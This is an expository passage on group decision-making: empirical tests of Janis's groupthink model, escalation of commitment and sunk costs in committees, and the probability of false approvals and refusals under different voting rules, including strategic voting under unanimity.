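Studies of real decisions have given Janis's model more support. In 1979, Philip Tetlock compared public statements by the leaders responsible for three of Janis's groupthink decisions (invading North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) with statements about the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Leaders in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and spoke more favourably of the United States and its allies. They did not speak more harshly of their opponents, although Janis listed stereotyping opponents as a symptom of groupthink. The statements date from the time of the decisions, so they are free of hindsight, but a president defending a war in public may simplify the issues on purpose.

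In 1992, Tetlock and colleagues tested Janis's model with the Q-sort, a method in which coders sort descriptive statements by how well each one fits a case. They applied it to historians' accounts of ten decisions and compared each resulting profile with ideal profiles of groupthink and careful decision-making. The results matched Janis's classifications of the seven cases he had analysed. They also indicated groupthink in Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany, where Janis had only suspected it.

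They also estimated how strongly each stage of the model was linked to the next. Faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as insulation and directive leadership, were strongly linked to agreement-seeking. Agreement-seeking was strongly linked to the symptoms, and the symptoms to poor decision-making. Cohesiveness and stress had only weak links to agreement-seeking. The strong links are the best support for the middle of Janis's model, but ten cases are few for estimating so many links. Some of the historians may also have read Janis, which could have influenced their accounts.

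McCauley reached a similar conclusion about structure from eight decisions, six of which he classed as groupthink. Insulation, homogeneity and leaders who promoted their own plan were the best predictors, but even these were far from reliable. Aldag and Fuller counted how often six of the antecedents appeared in McCauley's cases. They found 21 of a possible 36 (58 per cent) in the groupthink decisions and 5 of 12 (42 per cent) in the other two. Without the Watergate cover-up, the only case with all six, the figure for groupthink decisions falls to 50 per cent. Cohesiveness and external threat were present in all eight decisions, so these cases cannot show whether either one makes a difference.

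The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows how much a diagnosis of groupthink depends on who makes it. NASA launched the shuttle in cold weather after a contractor's engineers had argued against it, and seven astronauts died. Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer found 88 statements in the official accident report that bore on groupthink. Twice as many indicated its presence as its absence, and the ratio rose during the last 24 hours before launch.

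Aldag and Fuller think the rising ratio may show only that people were converging on a decision, which every group must do eventually. Esser and Lindoerfer acknowledged that the many flaws they found would fit any theory of poor decision-making. They also found no statements about cohesiveness.

Other analyses of the same report produced different results. Moorhead and colleagues found a cohesive group with all eight symptoms of groupthink. Esser, who reexamined the case alone in 1995, found five. His list left out the illusion of invulnerability, for which he and Lindoerfer had earlier found evidence.

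Analysts can also disagree about who belongs to the group. Bertram Raven concluded in 1974 that the 12 men around Nixon during Watergate did not much like one another and were held together by loyalty to him. Janis replied that only five of those men were the real decision-makers, and that those five did get along while planning the cover-up. He may have been right, but a theory is hard to refute if an analyst can choose the group after examining its friendships.

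### Cases chosen after the fiasco

Janis looked for fiascos and then asked what had gone wrong, as did many of his followers. Aldag and Fuller argue that this makes it impossible to learn what causes fiascos. If directive leaders dominated nine out of ten committees that failed, we would learn nothing about the effect of such leaders if they also dominated nine out of ten that succeeded. Hindsight is also a problem. Aldag and Fuller cite a 1986 study in which people who learned that a group had done badly inferred that it had worked badly.

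Janis included two successes, but two are not many, and he knew how they had ended. In 1987, he and two colleagues, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, scored 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973 for seven defects in the American decision-making. Crises with more defects tended to end worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. The objection applies less to this study because they did not pick only disasters. But the study tests only the last step of Janis's model, from poor decision-making to bad outcomes. Almost any theory predicts that careless decisions turn out worse, whatever made the group careless.

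The 1992 study by Tetlock and colleagues included two military rescues that had gone badly, one of the crew of the Mayaguez, a ship captured by Cambodian forces in 1975, and the other of the American hostages in Iran in 1980. Janis had suggested both as candidates for groupthink, but neither fitted the pattern, so knowing that a decision had ended badly did not automatically lead the coders to find groupthink. Hindsight may still have affected less careful studies. In 1984, Steve Smith had found all eight symptoms in the Iranian rescue.

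The conditions for groupthink can also be present without groupthink occurring. Christopher Neck and Moorhead studied the jury in the drug-trafficking trial of the car maker John DeLorean and found five of the antecedents but none of the symptoms. They credited the jury's methodical procedures for the absence of symptoms. As with Janis's own examples of successful decisions, a single case cannot show that the procedures made the difference.

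### Eight symptoms or one syndrome

Janis required that practically all the symptoms appear, which makes sense only if they tend to occur together. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, tested whether they do with 108 employees in 30 teams from five large companies. Each team picked a recent crisis, and its members separately rated how the team had behaved. The questionnaire covered six of the eight symptoms, leaving out mindguards and stereotypes of outsiders.

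If the symptoms formed one syndrome, a team that scored high on one should have scored high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of such agreement, is close to 1 when answers rise and fall together and close to 0 when they are unrelated. For the six symptoms it was 0.25, far below the usual minimum of about 0.7. Scores for pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalization tended to rise and fall together, as did those for the illusion of invulnerability, the illusion of unanimity and belief in the group's morality, but the two sets were largely unrelated.

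Teams that reported more pressure, self-censorship and rationalization also reported poorer decision-making (a correlation of 0.44), as Janis would expect. But teams that felt invulnerable, united and moral reported better decision-making and better results (a correlation of 0.47 with performance). To keep one person's mood from affecting both ratings, Choi and Kim compared symptoms reported by half of each team with performance reported by the other half. However, all the members knew how the crisis they were rating had turned out, and those who had come through it well may have remembered their team as united and confident. Choi and Kim call their results for the two sets of symptoms tentative.

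Other questionnaires have not revealed a single syndrome either. Moorhead and Montanari found four clusters instead of eight separate symptoms among 197 people. Turner and colleagues found mostly low correlations among the symptoms they measured.

Some defenders reply that not every symptom needs to be present. Esser and Lindoerfer treat groupthink like a medical syndrome, which a doctor can recognise without finding every sign. A committee with no enemy, for instance, cannot stereotype one. This is reasonable, but Janis rejected the looser standard, which also makes the theory harder to distinguish from others. Aldag and Fuller point out that confidence in a decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups, including successful ones.

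The standard is usually looser still in public debate. Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, used the word "groupthink" 15 times when he gave evidence to Parliament on the government's response to Covid-19. Aldag recounts that two social psychologists, Stephen Reicher and John Drury, objected that blaming groupthink hid the real reasons for the mistakes. If groupthink means whatever a group did before a bad outcome, the term can be applied to every fiasco and so can't help predict one.

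### The case for the defence

Defenders of the model can fairly say that laboratory groups are very unlike a cabinet at war. Students who meet for an hour have no shared history and can walk away from a bad decision. Turner and colleagues add that friends do not necessarily think of themselves as a group. Even Aldag and Fuller agree that experiments with students are a poor test, and note that none had used military strategists, managers or politicians. But the use of students does not fully explain the weak results for cohesiveness, because its link with agreement-seeking was also weak in the real governments that Tetlock and colleagues studied.

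The defenders' other main argument is that hardly anyone has tested the whole model. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in its first 25 years. An experiment with every combination of seven antecedents, each present or absent, would need 128 kinds of group, and most researchers have varied only two antecedents. The symptoms are also hard to measure. Some are private beliefs, and Esser notes that people cannot reliably report whether their colleagues are censoring themselves. On a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each symptom, answers about the same symptom were only weakly correlated (alphas of 0.02 to 0.46). With such poor measures, researchers might fail to detect a real syndrome.

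Esser concluded in 1998 that it was too early to judge the theory. That was generous even then, because a lack of complete tests can explain why nobody has confirmed the model, but not why cohesive groups often censored themselves less, or why seven of Park's results were the opposite of what the model predicted. In 2022, Aldag still thought people accepted the model more on intuition than on evidence, and that the shortage of tests had become more obvious since the 1990s.

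### Revised models

Several researchers have kept part of the theory but proposed a different cause. Turner and colleagues see groupthink as social identity maintenance, an effort to protect members' shared good opinion of their group when something threatens it. They reasoned that a group with a ready excuse for failure would have less need to protect its image. In their experiment with 123 students, they played background music to some of the threatened groups and told them that it would probably hurt their performance. These groups scored 3.68, compared with 2.17 for threatened groups without music. The music had made no difference in a trial with 40 other groups, so the excuse probably helped. But this is one result from one puzzle, and giving a real committee an excuse for failure would be an odd way to improve its decisions.

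Paul 't Hart distinguishes groupthink in a crisis, when members avoid facing a likely failure, from groupthink about an opportunity, when they are carried away by the prospect of success. In 1991, he and two colleagues had students play prison administrators during a riot. Groups whose members expected to answer for their decisions chose less risky options than groups whose members did not. The researchers thought accountability would work against groupthink in a crisis but not against overoptimism.

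Glen Whyte proposed in 1989 that many fiascos attributed to groupthink begin with the way a choice is framed. People often prefer a gamble to a certain loss, so if most members see a decision as a choice between losses, they will lean toward the gamble and discussion will push them further. Pressure to agree then leads the remaining members to go along. Unlike Janis's model, Whyte's predicts risk-taking directly, and it doesn't require anyone to feel invulnerable.

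In 2005, Robert Baron, who had argued in the 1970s that social comparison helps to cause polarization, accepted that the evidence did not support Janis's antecedents. He thought this was because groupthink is much more common than Janis had supposed. In his "ubiquity model", groupthink requires only that members identify with the group, that the group has clear norms on the issue, and that members lack confidence in their own ability to judge it. Many ordinary committees meet these conditions without being especially close-knit or facing a crisis.

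Baron's model can explain why experiments found so little difference between cohesive and other groups, since both would suffer from groupthink. But if most groups suffer from groupthink and most of their decisions do not end in disaster, groupthink alone cannot explain why a few do.

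## Escalation of commitment and sunk costs in groups

Most research on polarization and groupthink covers single decisions. Many committees, though, review the same project repeatedly, and by the third or fourth meeting the members are judging something they approved themselves.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that nobody can recover. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because of what people have already put into it. According to Kelly and Milkman's encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, it is a risk whenever someone invests in a plan and the results disappoint. Persistence is still justified when the future benefits outweigh the future costs. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* points out that people can persist too long with a futile project or abandon a good one too early.

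### A project that has used up 900

Suppose a project has consumed 900, needs another 100 to finish, and will then return either 80 or 150.

| Return if finished | Total if stopped now | Total if finished | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | −900 | −920 | −20 |
| 150 | −900 | −850 | +50 |

The committee should stop if the return will be 80 and finish if it will be 150. The 900 already spent appears in every total, so it doesn't affect the choice. With a return of 150, finishing the project loses 850 overall, but stopping it would lose 50 more. A committee can therefore be right to finish a project that it would have been foolish to start, because the full cost of 1,000 far exceeds the return of 150.

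A committee should sometimes spend more on an unpromising project to learn whether it is worth finishing. Suppose the project has a 25 per cent chance of returning 150 and a 75 per cent chance of returning 80. The expected return is 97.5, slightly less than the 100 it costs to finish, so the committee should stop. But suppose a trial costing 5 would reveal the return before anyone spends the 100. A quarter of the time, the trial would show that finishing will gain 50. The rest of the time, the committee would cancel the project and lose only the 5. The information is worth 12.5 on average, which is more than the trial costs, so the committee should pay for the trial before deciding whether to cancel.

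Reputation can also make it rational to continue. Suppose finishing a project will certainly return 80, which is 20 less than the remaining cost. If a building firm would lose future business worth 30 by abandoning the job, it gains 10 overall by finishing. If only the manager's career would suffer, finishing may be rational for her but still costs her employer 20. Stopping may indeed harm a manager's reputation. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision-makers who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warmer and more confident than those who did not. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed.

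### Staw's experiment and its replications

The psychologist Barry Staw published the founding experiment, "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy", in 1976. He asked 240 students at the University of Illinois to act as a financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would get $10 million for research and development. The rest learned that another officer had made that choice. Everyone then saw five years of results. Half the students saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and half saw the reverse. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the divisions.

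Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8 per cent of the new money, about $13 million, if it had done badly, but only 46 per cent, or $9.2 million, if it had done well. Students who had inherited the choice gave roughly $8 million to $9.5 million in either case. The first investment was $10 million for everyone, so the amount sunk cannot explain the difference. Staw attributed it to self-justification, in which people back a bad choice to show themselves and others that it was not so bad.

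These students may not have made a mistake. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) argue in *Escalation Bias* that the case had too little information to work out which division would earn more from the new money, so a student could reasonably have backed either one. They reran the experiment with decisions about advertising and product design, using only people who had made the first choice themselves. Across seven comparisons, the 365 students put 54.1 per cent of the money back into their first choice after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. In an earlier replication by Singer and Singer, 96 people in the condition where Staw had found the strongest effect put only 46 per cent into the failing division.

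Two recent replications reused Staw's original decision about research and development and got different results. Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) gave a Polish translation to 365 people. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, and who had made the first choice had no detectable effect (p = 0.828). But the researchers left out the step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing, which may have made the students more attached to that choice.

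*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) followed the original more closely, with 400 Americans recruited online. The table shows the average amount, in millions of dollars, that participants put into the division that had received the first investment.

| Results so far | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
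|---|---|---|
| Good | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Bad | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Participants allocated more money to an option when they were personally responsible for choosing it, and the effect was nearly as large as in Staw's experiment (a standardized difference of 0.41, against 0.49 originally). But they allocated less after bad results, the opposite of what Staw found, and responsibility did not raise the allocation more after failure than after success.

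The evidence that people sometimes honour sunk costs is stronger when one option is plainly worse. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, people worked to earn a lottery ticket and could then swap it for a dominant one, which was better whatever their taste for risk. Most swapped, but 23 per cent kept the worse ticket. The endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it, accounted for only about a third of this. So some people do honour sunk costs even when the rewards are real.

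### Individuals and groups compared

A group could plausibly do better or worse than a person alone. With more people, someone is more likely to notice that the money already spent cannot be recovered. If nobody notices, or nobody wants to mention it, the members can give one another reasons to continue.

Max Bazerman, Toni Giuliano and Alan Appelman made the first direct comparison of individuals and groups in 1984, using a version of Staw's case in which the first investment had gone badly. Both gave the failing division more money when they had chosen it themselves. Overall, groups and individuals did not differ reliably. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* also reports that groups escalated when they were responsible for the earlier decision.

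In 1993, Glen Whyte found that groups escalated their commitment to losing projects more often than individuals did, and also invested more. He was testing the idea, which he had earlier applied to groupthink, that people gamble to avoid a certain loss. Cancelling a project makes its loss certain, while continuing offers some hope of winning the money back, so even someone who did not approve the project should be tempted to continue. Most of Whyte's participants did choose to continue when someone else had spent the money, though escalation was more common when they were responsible for the spending themselves.

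Majority voting could produce some of that difference in frequency, since it magnifies whichever choice is already popular. *Investment Decisions by Individuals and Groups in 'Sunk Cost' Situations* (Smith, Tindale and Steiner, 1998) found signs of this. Both individuals and groups showed the sunk cost effect, and within groups a majority that made the error had more power than a minority that reasoned correctly. One might hope for a different result on a question with a defensible right answer, since a single member who sees it ought to be able to convince the others.

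Differences between groups and individuals may also take time to appear. In *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* (2001), individuals and groups of three made a series of investments in a modified version of Staw's case. Groups put more into the failing course than individuals did, but only after repeated decisions. The psychologist Donald Hantula described a similar result among business students in an interview with the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International. Escalation persisted more in groups than in individuals, whether or not the members had worked together before, and it was stronger when members' own choices differed more from the group's decision.

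| Experiment | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|
| Bazerman, Giuliano and Appelman | No reliable difference overall |
| Whyte | Escalated more often and further |
| Smith, Tindale and Steiner | Both showed the sunk cost effect |
| *Comparison of allocations by individuals and interacting groups* | Went further, but only after repeated decisions |
| Hantula's business students | Escalation persisted more |

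Deciding together did not solve the problem in any of these experiments, and it made the problem worse in three of them. But the experiments used small groups and mostly imaginary money, and several rely on the same case that Armstrong and colleagues criticised for having no correct answer. The finding that groups become worse with repetition is probably the most relevant to real committees, and it deserves a large replication.

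### Which causes matter most

Staw and Jerry Ross sorted the possible causes of escalation into four kinds: features of the project, the psychology of the decision-maker, social pressures and the structure of the organization. In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and three colleagues used this scheme in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They found that both sunk costs and personal responsibility increased escalation on average. These averages may be too high, because the failed attempts to replicate Staw's findings give some reason to suspect that researchers who found no effect tended not to publish. Most experiments had examined only individuals, so in 2018 Sleesman and another team reviewed the causes at the level of individuals, groups and organizations.

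A preference for the chosen course now appears to be the main psychological cause of escalation. In two experiments reported in *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) found that people responsible for a decision liked the chosen course more than others did and invested more in it. Responsibility had no further effect once the researchers took that preference into account. People who had not made the decision but agreed with it escalated about as much as those who had made it.

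This explanation also fits the replication by Dhanda and colleagues better than self-justification does. Their participants favoured one division after good results as well as bad ones, as people would if they simply preferred it. If they had needed to justify a mistake, they should have favoured it mainly after bad results.

Preference may work partly by changing how people read evidence. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that people who had started a project interpreted later information in favour of further investment, and that this bias explained part of the effect of responsibility. Responsibility therefore still matters as a source of preference, even if it has no effect of its own. The size of the sunk cost is probably the next most important factor. It led to a clear error in the lottery experiment by Ronayne and colleagues, but only among a minority of participants.

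Ambiguity about how a project is doing also contributes to escalation. In a laboratory simulation of software marketing, people who had received ambiguous feedback raised their investment when the results turned bad, while those who had received clear feedback did not. Having a standard for judging the results reduced the effect.

Social and structural causes are the hardest to rank, because experiments with students cannot last the years these causes take to develop. The evidence comes largely from case histories such as Ross and Staw's account of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. The expected cost rose from about $75 million in the 1960s to more than $5 billion, and the plant never went into commercial operation. Many people's jobs and a utility's finances depended on finishing it. But researchers choose such cases because they ended badly, as Janis did with his fiascos.

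### How a committee can escalate without polarizing

A committee can escalate its commitment even if discussion changes nobody's mind. Suppose five members approved a project's first two stages and must now decide on a third. On a scale from 1 (cancel) to 7 (continue), they average 5 both before and after the meeting. They have not polarized, and if they decide by their average, there is no choice shift either. But suppose five equally qualified people who had never seen the project would average 3 after reading the same file. The two-point gap already existed before the meeting, and it comes from the members' attachment to a project they had approved and their more favorable reading of the evidence.

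The usual experiment on group risk would miss this, because it compares a group's decision with its own members' earlier opinions. Finding the gap requires comparing the group with people who took no part in the earlier approvals. Some of the gap may still be justified, because the old members may know that the project's engineers have solved similar problems before, or that the bad quarter had a harmless cause. In a fair test, the newcomers would have that knowledge too.

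The two effects can also add up. If five members average 5 because they approved the earlier stages, they already lean toward continuing, and discussion may then raise their average to 6. A committee that would have been evenly divided if its members were new to the project could therefore end up strongly in favour.

### A different decider at each stage

If attachment to an earlier decision causes escalation, an organization can ask someone else to make the next one. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput found some evidence for this approach in a 1997 field study of 132 California banks. Banks whose senior managers had changed were more likely to recognize and write off bad loans. The new managers may have been less attached to the loans. They may also have wanted to record the losses early, while they could still blame their predecessors.

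Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested the remedy in a working organization and found only conditional support for it. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) tested whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation, and FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, classes the outcome as mixed.

Research on preferences suggests that replacing the decision-maker might fail, because a new one who already likes the project is nearly as likely to escalate as the old one. *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), by Brian Gunia, Niro Sivanathan and Adam Galinsky, found that people put more into a failing plan started by someone else if they had taken that person's point of view or had something in common with them, even when doing so cost them money. Replacing a committee's chair with the deputy who helped write the original proposal would therefore change very little.

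A new decision-maker who knows only a project's poor results may make the opposite mistake and cancel it just before it would have succeeded. One compromise is to let the people who know the project present the evidence while others decide, although the presenters may slant the evidence in the project's favour.

### Rules fixed in advance

Many organizations divide a project into stages and review it before paying for the next stage. These reviews force a decision at a set time on a project that might otherwise continue because nobody questioned it. But each approval also gives the members one more decision to defend, so reviews are more useful if the organization decides beforehand what result would end the project.

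Itamar Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that people escalated less if they had first set a minimum target and agreed to change course if they missed it. People also escalated less when they were judged on how they had reached their decision instead of on how it had turned out. A weaker commitment may be enough. *Planning to deliberate thoroughly* (Doerflinger and colleagues, 2017) describes three experiments, two of them based on poker, in which people planned to stop and think at a critical moment. The plan did not commit them to quitting, but they stuck less to a failing course than people who had made no such plan. These participants decided alone, so the result shows only that the method might help committees.

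A stopping rule also has to use the right numbers. Suppose a committee had decided to cancel the project in the example above if its expected total cost passed 950. With 900 spent and 100 still to pay, the rule would end the project even if finishing it would bring in 150, and the organization would be 50 worse off. A better rule compares the remaining cost with the expected return. It is harder to enforce, however, because the committee has to estimate the return, and members who like the project will tend to overestimate it. Someone outside the committee could make the estimate, or the rule could rely on a result that leaves little room for interpretation, such as a failed safety test.

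Members can also get round a rule by changing it or by avoiding the facts that would trigger it. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) described a bank that examined loans more closely once staff had classed the borrower as risky, and staff became reluctant to class borrowers that way. A past mistake may also affect how people apply a rule. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that wrongly continuing an earlier project and wrongly cancelling one had different effects on later escalation. The power to waive a stopping rule should therefore lie with someone who did not approve the earlier stages and who must give written reasons.

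## Voting rules, vetoes and unanimity

An outsider who can refuse to waive a stopping rule holds a veto, the power to block an approval single-handedly. Vetoes and voting rules affect how often a committee approves something unsafe (a false approval) or refuses something safe (a false refusal). In the earlier example of five members with five limits, the voting rule mattered because the members disagreed about how much risk to accept. It also matters when members agree on how much risk to accept but misjudge the evidence.

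### Three fallible reviewers

Suppose three reviewers examine every product a company wants to sell. Each passes a safe product with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve, a safe product passes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, and an unsafe one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008.

| Approvals needed | Safe product passes | Unsafe product passes |
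|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.729 | 0.008 |
| Two of three | 0.972 | 0.104 |
| Any one | 0.999 | 0.488 |

Requiring two of three members to approve, rather than any one, cuts false approvals from 48.8 to 10.4 per cent of unsafe products, while raising false refusals only from 0.1 to 2.8 per cent of safe ones. Requiring unanimity cuts false approvals further, to 0.8 per cent, but raises false refusals much more, to 27.1 per cent.

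*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the general formula. If at least *k* of *n* reviewers must approve, and each passes a product with probability *p*, the chance of approval is the sum of C(*n*, *j*) × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ for every *j* from *k* to *n*, where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*. Raising *k* lowers this chance for both safe and unsafe products. With a fixed number of equally good reviewers, a stricter rule therefore makes the committee less likely to approve an unsafe product but more likely to reject a safe one.

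The figures change a great deal if the reviewers share their errors. Suppose all three make the same judgement half the time, perhaps because they rely on the same test report, and judge independently the other half. Unanimity now passes an unsafe product with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008, or 0.104, which is 13 times as often as when they always judged independently. Requiring two approvals from three independent reviewers gives the same false approval rate but refuses only 2.8 per cent of safe products, compared with 18.6 per cent for the unanimous committee with shared errors. Adding reviewers to that committee hardly helps, because even a thousand would all make the same judgement half the time and so pass an unsafe product at least 10 per cent of the time.

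### The jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a committee's vote is the Condorcet jury theorem, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is greater than one half, and voters err independently. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent.

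If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 per cent of the time. Reviewers can be good at recognising safe products but bad at recognising unsafe ones. If each reviewer passed 60 per cent of unsafe products, a larger committee that decided by majority would pass more of them. The theorem covers only majority voting. If twelve of the reviewers in the example had to agree, and each voted on separate evidence, they would pass 28 per cent of safe products.

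Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe Condorcet's result as one of a family of theorems about when many people judge better than few. Of the theorem's assumptions, independence fails most often in committees, because members read the same papers and tend to have similar training. If everyone follows one opinion leader, the majority is no more likely to be right than that leader.

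Independence is also hard to combine with the assumption that members are usually right, as Dietrich (2008) argues in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. When reviewers judge a single product from a fixed set of test results, they may well err independently, but they are not necessarily likely to be right, because the results may be misleading. Over many products, reviewers are usually right because most test results point the right way. But their errors then cluster on the few products with misleading results, which are the ones that matter most to a safety committee.

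Complete agreement can even be a bad sign. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that when someone may have bribed or intimidated the judges, a unanimous vote to convict is less trustworthy than a conviction with some dissent. The Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, had a rule of acquitting any defendant whom every judge voted to convict. Suppose there are 23 reviewers of the quality described above, with a 5 per cent chance that someone has pressured all of them into approving. Without pressure, all 23 would approve a safe product only 9 per cent of the time, so many unanimous approvals come from pressured panels. A unanimous approval is therefore only 2.7 times as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one. A vote of 22 to 1 rules out pressure on the whole panel, and the product is almost certainly safe.

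### Approvals in series and in parallel

Many organisations have no committee vote, only a chain of people who must each sign. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, compared this arrangement, which they call a hierarchy, with a "polyarchy", in which a project that one person rejects can go to another for approval. If each of two people accepts a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability *p*² and a polyarchy with probability *p*(2 − *p*). With the reviewers in the example, a two-person hierarchy passes 81 per cent of safe products and 4 per cent of unsafe ones, while a two-person polyarchy passes 99 per cent and 36 per cent.

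The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice between them depends on whether products that split the reviewers are worth releasing on average. A safe product splits the reviewers 18 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 32 per cent. If half of all products are safe and the two mistakes are equally bad, the company should require both approvals, so that products with split verdicts are refused. If 90 per cent of products are safe, most split verdicts concern safe products. The company should then accept either approval, unless the harm from releasing an unsafe product is more than about five times the benefit of releasing a safe one.

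The same condition applies when deciding whether a single reviewer needs a second one. Requiring a second signature changes the outcome only if the reviewers split, with the first approving and the second refusing.

Combining the two arrangements can reduce both mistakes. Suppose a single reviewer approves 90 per cent of safe products and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. If four such reviewers work in two pairs, and a product passes when both members of either pair approve it, 96.4 per cent of safe products pass and 7.8 per cent of unsafe ones. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough layers of such review would make screening perfect, however fallible the reviewers, provided they are better than chance. In practice the cost of so many reviews prevents this, and errors shared between reviewers would too.

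Series approval takes fewer reviews than a committee vote because later reviewers see only the products that earlier ones have passed. With three reviewers, an unsafe product gets an average of 1.24 reviews in series, compared with three reviews in a committee. But a reviewer who knows that a colleague has already approved a product may just copy the decision. The same can happen when committee members vote aloud in turn, as the advisory committees of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once did.

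### Strategic voting

All these calculations assume that people vote according to their own evidence. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that rational jurors often would not do so if conviction required a unanimous vote. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eleven vote to convict. If those eleven are voting on their own evidence, they have all seen signs of guilt, so a juror who has seen a sign of innocence should probably still conclude that the defendant is guilty and vote to convict.

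If every juror reasoned this way and ignored the evidence, their votes would carry no information. So in equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, jurors who have seen signs of innocence vote to convict only some of the time. That is enough to make unanimous juries convict more innocent people than majority juries. As the jury grows, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant falls towards zero under majority rule but not under unanimity.

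How this result applies to products depends on which decision needs everyone's agreement. If approval must be unanimous, approval corresponds to conviction, even though it sounds more lenient, and an unsafe product corresponds to an innocent defendant. Strategic voting then leads some members to approve products that failed their own tests, which increases false approvals. If refusal must be unanimous, strategic voting leads some members to refuse products that passed their own tests, which increases false refusals.

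To illustrate the result, suppose the three reviewers must approve a product unanimously, half of all products are safe, and approving an unsafe product is as bad as rejecting a safe one. A product fails one reviewer's test, a result eight times as likely for an unsafe product as for a safe one. Her vote matters only if the other two approve, and each of them is 4.5 times as likely to approve a safe product as an unsafe one. The odds that the product is safe are therefore 4.5 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 2.5 to 1, so she should approve it.

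In the symmetric equilibrium, where all the reviewers follow the same strategy, a reviewer who sees a failed test still approves 15 per cent of the time. The committee then passes 3.4 per cent of unsafe products instead of 0.8 per cent, which is still much lower than the 10.4 per cent it passes under a two-thirds vote.

The harm from requiring unanimity appears in larger committees. With twelve reviewers, a reviewer who sees a failed test still votes to approve 76 per cent of the time, and the committee passes 7.7 per cent of unsafe products. A rule requiring seven votes out of twelve would pass only 0.4 per cent. Unanimity also blocks about 25 per cent of safe products, compared with 0.1 per cent under the seven-vote rule.

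| Rule for twelve reviewers | Safe product passes | Unsafe product passes |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, voting on their own evidence | 28% | almost never |
| All twelve, voting strategically | 75% | 7.7% |
| Seven of twelve | 99.9% | 0.4% |

Higher stakes can restore honest voting in a small committee. If a false approval is ten times as bad as a false refusal, a reviewer needs odds of 10 to 1 before approving, so she will not ignore her failed test at odds of 2.5 to 1. In the committee of twelve, eleven approvals and one failed test would give odds of about 1.9 million to 1, high enough for even a very cautious reviewer to approve. But that figure assumes that her eleven colleagues did not all rely on the same report.

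### What discussion changes

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, jurors vote without talking to one another. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, analyzed two versions of the model that were closer to a real trial. In one, jurors could communicate in a limited way before voting. In the other, a jury that did not agree produced a mistrial instead of an acquittal. For each version, Coughlan identified conditions under which jurors would vote according to their own impressions, and showed that unanimity then made fewer errors than any other rule.

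If a split jury leads to a mistrial, a single vote to acquit no longer frees the defendant. A juror's vote can then change the outcome either when all the other jurors vote to convict or when they all vote to acquit. The second case gives a juror with evidence of innocence a reason to vote to acquit. A product committee would be in a similar position if it could approve or reject a product only by unanimous vote, and a split vote sent the product back for more tests.

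Sharing test results before the vote helps because none of the three reviewers then has to guess what the others have seen. Suppose two tests passed and one failed, so the odds of safety are about 2.5 to 1. Reviewers who all require the same odds will now vote the same way, approving if they require even odds and refusing if they require 10 to 1, so the voting rule makes no difference.

Gerardi and Yariv (2006), in *Deliberative Voting*, proved more generally that if jurors can talk freely before they vote, every rule short of unanimity allows the same set of equilibrium outcomes. In their proof, the group settles on an answer through discussion, and then everyone votes for it. If eleven of twelve jurors vote the same way and the rule requires seven or nine votes, the twelfth cannot change the outcome, so nobody has a reason to vote differently.

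Voting rules can still matter in practice. The theorem shows which outcomes are possible under each rule, but a group might reach one of them under majority voting and another under a two-thirds rule. The theorem also leaves out vetoes. If approval must be unanimous, one member can depart from the plan and change the result, so unanimity allows only some of the outcomes possible under the other rules. Gerardi and Yariv's result is therefore a reason to doubt that raising the required votes from six of eleven to eight will matter much, but that doubt does not extend to introducing a veto.

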